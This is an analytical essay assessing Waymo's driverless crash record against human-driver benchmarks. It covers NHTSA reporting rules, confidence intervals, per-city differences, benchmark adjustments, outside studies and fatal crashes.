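Most of the problems that make chatbot harm hard to count don't apply to robotaxis, and their harm rate can be compared with that of human drivers on the same streets. Waymo publishes its miles and its crashes, so outsiders can follow every term of the equation in its estimate.

### Exposure, detection and events

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The total six months earlier, which left out Atlanta, was 170.7 million, so more than a third of the miles are recent. Both totals come from Waymo, and no national rule requires companies to report mileage. Exaggerated mileage would lower every crash rate in proportion, but Waymo would have to overstate its miles more than fivefold to make an ordinary injury record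 look like the one it reports.

Detection depends on crash reports to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Since 2021, its Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes that happen while an automated driving system is on, or within 30 seconds of its use. At first, the order covered even the slightest scrape. Since June 2025, according to release notes from Waymo (2025), companies have had to report a crash without injuries only if the damage exceeds $1,000, the automated car struck something, or no other vehicle was involved. They must still report every alleged injury and every airbag deployment, so the detection probability for these is probably close to 1. By contrast, the AI Incident Database hardly tracked California's collision reports.

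The reports need cleaning before anyone counts them, because companies file updates and their contractors file duplicates. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reduced 1,692 records from all companies to 977 separate incidents.

Waymo counts three main kinds of crash. In an any-injury crash, someone inside or outside the Waymo reports an injury. In an airbag crash, an airbag deploys in at least one vehicle. A crash counts as "serious injury or worse" only if a police report records a death or an incapacitating injury.

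Waymo counts crashes that its cars did nothing to cause, as long as the car was in traffic and something touched it, so it doesn't subtract the background, b. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was the main contributor in only 5 of 64 driverless crashes, and possibly in 5 more. But the human figures also include blameless drivers, so the comparison fairly measures how often a car is involved in a crash, though not how often it causes one.

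### The serious-injury figure

Waymo gives its serious-injury rate as 0.01 per million miles, which after rounding could mean two, three or four crashes. It also says that its cars had 55 fewer of these crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 94.82%. The expected number for human drivers is therefore

55 / 0.9482 ≈ 58,

and Waymo's own count is 58 − 55 = 3. The percentages for individual cities imply the same total, with two crashes in San Francisco and one in Phoenix.

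The exact 95% interval for a count of 3 is 0.62 to 8.77. Dividing by the exposure gives 1.1 serious crashes per 100 million miles, with an interval of 0.23 to 3.2, compared with about 21 for human drivers. Relative to the 58 crashes expected of human drivers over the same distance, the interval for the count implies a reduction of between 85% and 99%. The reported reduction of 95% is a good single estimate, but three events are too few to establish it precisely.

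The count may also be slightly too low, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the police report. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* describes a speeding SUV that hit a stopped Waymo in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, in June 2026. Waymo told NHTSA that the SUV's driver was seriously injured. The one crash counted in Phoenix is almost certainly a fatal crash from 2025, so the Scottsdale crash is apparently missing from the total. Including it would lower the reduction to 93%.

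The Machine Record has since reported three more crashes with serious injuries. *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* covers one in Los Angeles in July, and the others were in Los Angeles in September and Atlanta in October. In all three, another driver hit the Waymo. If the fleet kept up its pace from early 2026, it drove about 67 million miles from July to October, and human drivers would have had about 14 serious crashes over that distance. If police confirm these three crashes and the one in Scottsdale, and there are no others, the total becomes 7 crashes against about 72 expected, or 90% fewer.

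The other outcomes have much larger counts. The table recovers them in the same way and treats the human benchmark as exact.

| Outcome | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Airbag in the Waymo (without Atlanta) | 13 | 286 | 95% | 92% to 98% |

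The improvement varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. In rear-end crashes, it had 88 where human drivers would have had 169, and these 88 make up almost half of its remaining injury crashes. In most of them, the other driver failed to stop. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about one-eighth as often as they were struck.

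### Differences between cities

| City | Miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark rate | Reduction | Serious crashes, actual and expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 1 and 9.5 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 2 and 33 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 0 and 10 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 0 and 3.6 |
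| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 0 and 1.9 |

Waymo's injury rate differs between cities by a factor of only 1.7, while the human rate differs by a factor of 3.4. The 90% figure for San Francisco therefore reflects driving in that city at least as much as it reflects Waymo.

Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, where it observed none. An observed count of zero is compatible with an expected count of up to 3.69, so the true reduction in Los Angeles could be as small as 63%. In Austin and Atlanta, Waymo could be no safer than human drivers.

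### Building the benchmark

The benchmark rate comes from state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. Waymo limits this data to passenger vehicles and excludes freeways.

It then counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that travels 100 miles and then hits a human driver's car has the same crash rate as each of them, yet it would look twice as dangerous compared with one crash per 200 miles. US crashes involve an average of 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes instead of vehicles would nearly halve the benchmark.

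The next adjustment reweights the human crash rate to match where Waymo drives, using the same method that was used to compare two chatbots on a common mix of conversations. Waymo divides each city into small areas and weights each area's human crash rate by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. If Waymo's cars drive a larger share of their miles in high-crash areas than human drivers do, the benchmark goes up.

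NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Waymo divides the human any-injury rate by 0.68 to include them. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons probably make Waymo look slightly worse than it is.

Teoh and colleagues used average human rates for whole urban areas, so comparing their rates with Waymo's benchmarks shows how much the reweighting matters. After the same correction for unreported crashes, their injury rates are 1.96 per million miles in Phoenix and 2.54 in Los Angeles, almost identical to Waymo's benchmarks. In San Francisco their rate is 1.87, compared with Waymo's benchmark of 6.71.

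| Benchmark | Reduction in any-injury crashes | Reduction in serious crashes |
|---|---|---|
| As Waymo published it | 82% | 95% |
| Without the correction for unreported crashes | 74% | 95% |
| With whole-area rates instead of reweighted ones | about 68% | about 91% |
| Without either adjustment | about 53% | about 91% |
| With crashes instead of crashed vehicles | about 68% | about 91% |

The whole-area rows are approximate because the two benchmarks also cover different years and vehicles. The any-injury figures in those rows leave out Atlanta, and the serious-crash figures assume that the serious-crash benchmark would shrink as much as the injury benchmark.

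Reweighting is correct because crowded streets have more crashes per mile. But it changes the San Francisco benchmark so much that the 90% figure there warrants more caution than the 71% in Phoenix, where the two benchmarks agree. Waymo still does better than human drivers in every row.

### Evidence from outside the company

Waymo employees wrote most of the research behind these figures. Several of the papers appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and the company publishes the files needed to repeat the calculations. In a separate study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, Teoh and colleagues read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22% of the crashes to the police.

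For Waymo's driverless cars, that left 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75%). Waymo's cars had 14 injury crashes, a rate 81% below the human rate. Another 7 crashes were of unknown severity, and counting them all as injury crashes would shrink that reduction to about 72%. The overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where Waymo had just two crashes.

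This study made its own judgements but relied on Waymo for both the mileage data and the crash descriptions. Such descriptions may favour the company that writes them. When Jang used a language model to analyse descriptions from all companies, it identified only 7 of 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. This is a good reason to distrust estimates of fault, but it matters less for determining whether an airbag deployed or an ambulance came.

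Insurance claims are another way to detect harm. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied 25.3 million driverless miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that the cars had nine property-damage claims and two injury claims, 88% and 92% fewer than human drivers in the same regions. Compared with recent car models that have modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Because there were only two injury claims, the interval around the 92% is wide, roughly 71% to 99%. Liability claims also depend partly on who was at fault, so this study comes closer to measuring the harm that Waymo causes.

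One outside study reached the opposite conclusion. In July 2026, researchers at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans reported that Waymo's rate of serious crashes was 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire drivers. They have since retracted the comparison because of discrepancies in the city's data. *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026) includes an editor's note about the retraction. Even correct data would have shown little, because with only three Waymo crashes the true ratio could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4. Professional drivers would still be a useful comparison if reliable figures for them could be found.

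### Is the comparison fair?

Zipper (2026) makes the best-known case for doubt in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. He interviewed Henry Liu, an engineering professor, who objects that Waymo has driven mostly on streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Waymo's benchmark also leaves out freeways, so the result doesn't compare city streets with freeways, but it doesn't measure Waymo's safety on freeways either. Some mismatch in speed limits remains on other roads. In the data of Teoh and colleagues, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened where the limit was 25 miles per hour or lower, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo reweights its benchmark by area but not by speed limit, so the benchmark for serious injuries may be somewhat too high.

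Time of day could bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Human drivers crash more per mile late at night, and Waymo can't correct for this because public mileage data give only annual averages. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, about 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If this is because Waymo does proportionally more of its driving at night, the human benchmark is too low and Waymo's advantage is larger than it appears.

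The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. That suits the question of what happens when robotaxis replace current traffic, but a careful, sober driver may want to know whether a Waymo is safer than they are. Nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover, so Waymo can't calculate their crash rate. If it were half the average, the benchmark would be 29 serious crashes instead of 58, and Waymo's reduction would be 90%, with an interval starting at 70%.

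A bigger problem is that about half of Waymo's driverless crashes happen with nobody in the car, so fewer people are there to get hurt. Jang found that 44% of driverless crashes with passengers on board caused an injury, compared with 28% of all driverless crashes. If all Waymo crashes caused injuries at the higher rate, its 183 injury crashes would become about 285 and the reduction would fall from 82% to 72%. This correction is rough because trips with passengers follow different routes. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes are also down by 82%, so empty cars can't explain most of the improvement.

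Software updates also make pooling a problem. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering, told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates, but Waymo combines every version since 2020. An outsider can partly do this by looking only at the first half of 2026, when Waymo drove about 92 million miles in the four cities other than Atlanta. Human drivers would have had about 20 serious crashes over that distance. Two of Waymo's three serious crashes almost certainly happened in 2025, which leaves at most one, or two if Scottsdale is included. The upper end of the interval for two crashes is 7.2, so the reduction would still be at least 64%. These figures can't rule out a future update that makes the cars less safe.

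A low average crash rate can also hide a specific danger. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating a crash in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Overall, Waymo had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, where human drivers would have had about 93. Suppose one of those 93 would have happened beside a school, and three of Waymo's 7 did. Waymo would then be three times as dangerous as human drivers near schools, with the same overall average. Detecting this would require Waymo to publish how often its cars pass schools and school buses.

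Zipper also warns that robotaxis are likely to increase total driving. Suppose half of Waymo's miles are empty and its injury crash rate per mile is 18% of the human rate. Then 100 Waymo miles include 50 with passengers and involve as many injury crashes as 18 miles of human driving. Injury crashes would still fall overall if more than 18 of those 50 passenger miles replaced human driving, but would rise if fewer did because passengers would otherwise have taken trains or stayed at home.

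Zipper concludes that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than a human-driven one. That conclusion is reasonable for robotaxis in general, because Waymo's competitors publish too little data. But for Waymo on city streets, the injury and airbag data already contradicted it in January 2026, and the later study by Teoh and colleagues makes it even harder to defend. Zipper's claims about deaths are much better supported.

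### Deaths

Two known fatal crashes fall within Waymo's 271.3 million miles, and a third happened soon afterwards.

| Date and place | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 January 2025, San Francisco | A Tesla travelling at 98 mph hit a line of cars at a red light. An occupant of one car died, and that car bumped an empty Waymo. |
| 14 September 2025, Tempe, Arizona | A motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. Another car then hit the motorcyclist and drove away. |
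| 7 August 2026, Dallas | A vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw him into the path of an empty Waymo, which slowed but struck him. He died in hospital. |

The accounts of the three crashes come from Miller's *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (2026); Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) and Waymo's report to NHTSA; and CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Alvarez's *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (2026) adds that the police blamed nobody for the Dallas crash. Waymo's car does not appear to have started the sequence of events in any of the three.

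In Zipper's article, the researcher Matthew Raifman divides the 127 million miles Waymo had driven at the time by two deaths and gets one death per 64 million miles, worse than the American average of one per 80 million. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* points out that this comparison mixes two units. The national figure divides all deaths by the miles of all vehicles, while Raifman's counts each death entirely against Waymo, although several vehicles were involved. Koopman's method divides each death by the number of vehicles in the crash, which gives Waymo 1/3 of a death for the Tempe crash and 1/7 for the one in San Francisco, or about 0.5 in total.

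Comparing fatal crashes per vehicle is simpler. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about 6 fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo vehicles were in two, which is 67% fewer, but the 95% interval runs from 96% fewer to 21% more. Driving the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation would not be enough to show whether Waymo's rate is lower either, because that figure assumed no deaths. Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven far enough to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths.

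The Argument says it is reasonable to expect fewer deaths from a car that has so many fewer serious crashes. That is probably right, but deaths may fall by less than serious crashes do. Two of Waymo's three serious crashes were fatal, compared with 10% to 18% of human drivers' serious crashes, depending on the benchmark. Three crashes are far too few to establish a pattern. A higher fatal share is plausible, though, because a careful robotaxi can avoid its own mistakes but can do little about a car that hits a stationary queue at 98 mph.

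The distance Waymo must drive to show that its fatal crash rate is lower than that of human drivers depends on how much lower it is. If Waymo's true rate is one-third of the human rate, about 415 million miles would give it an 80% chance of showing a lower rate at 95% confidence. At its pace in early 2026, Waymo would reach that distance around March 2027. Koopman estimates about 2 billion miles, which would be right if Waymo's true rate were about 65% of the human rate.
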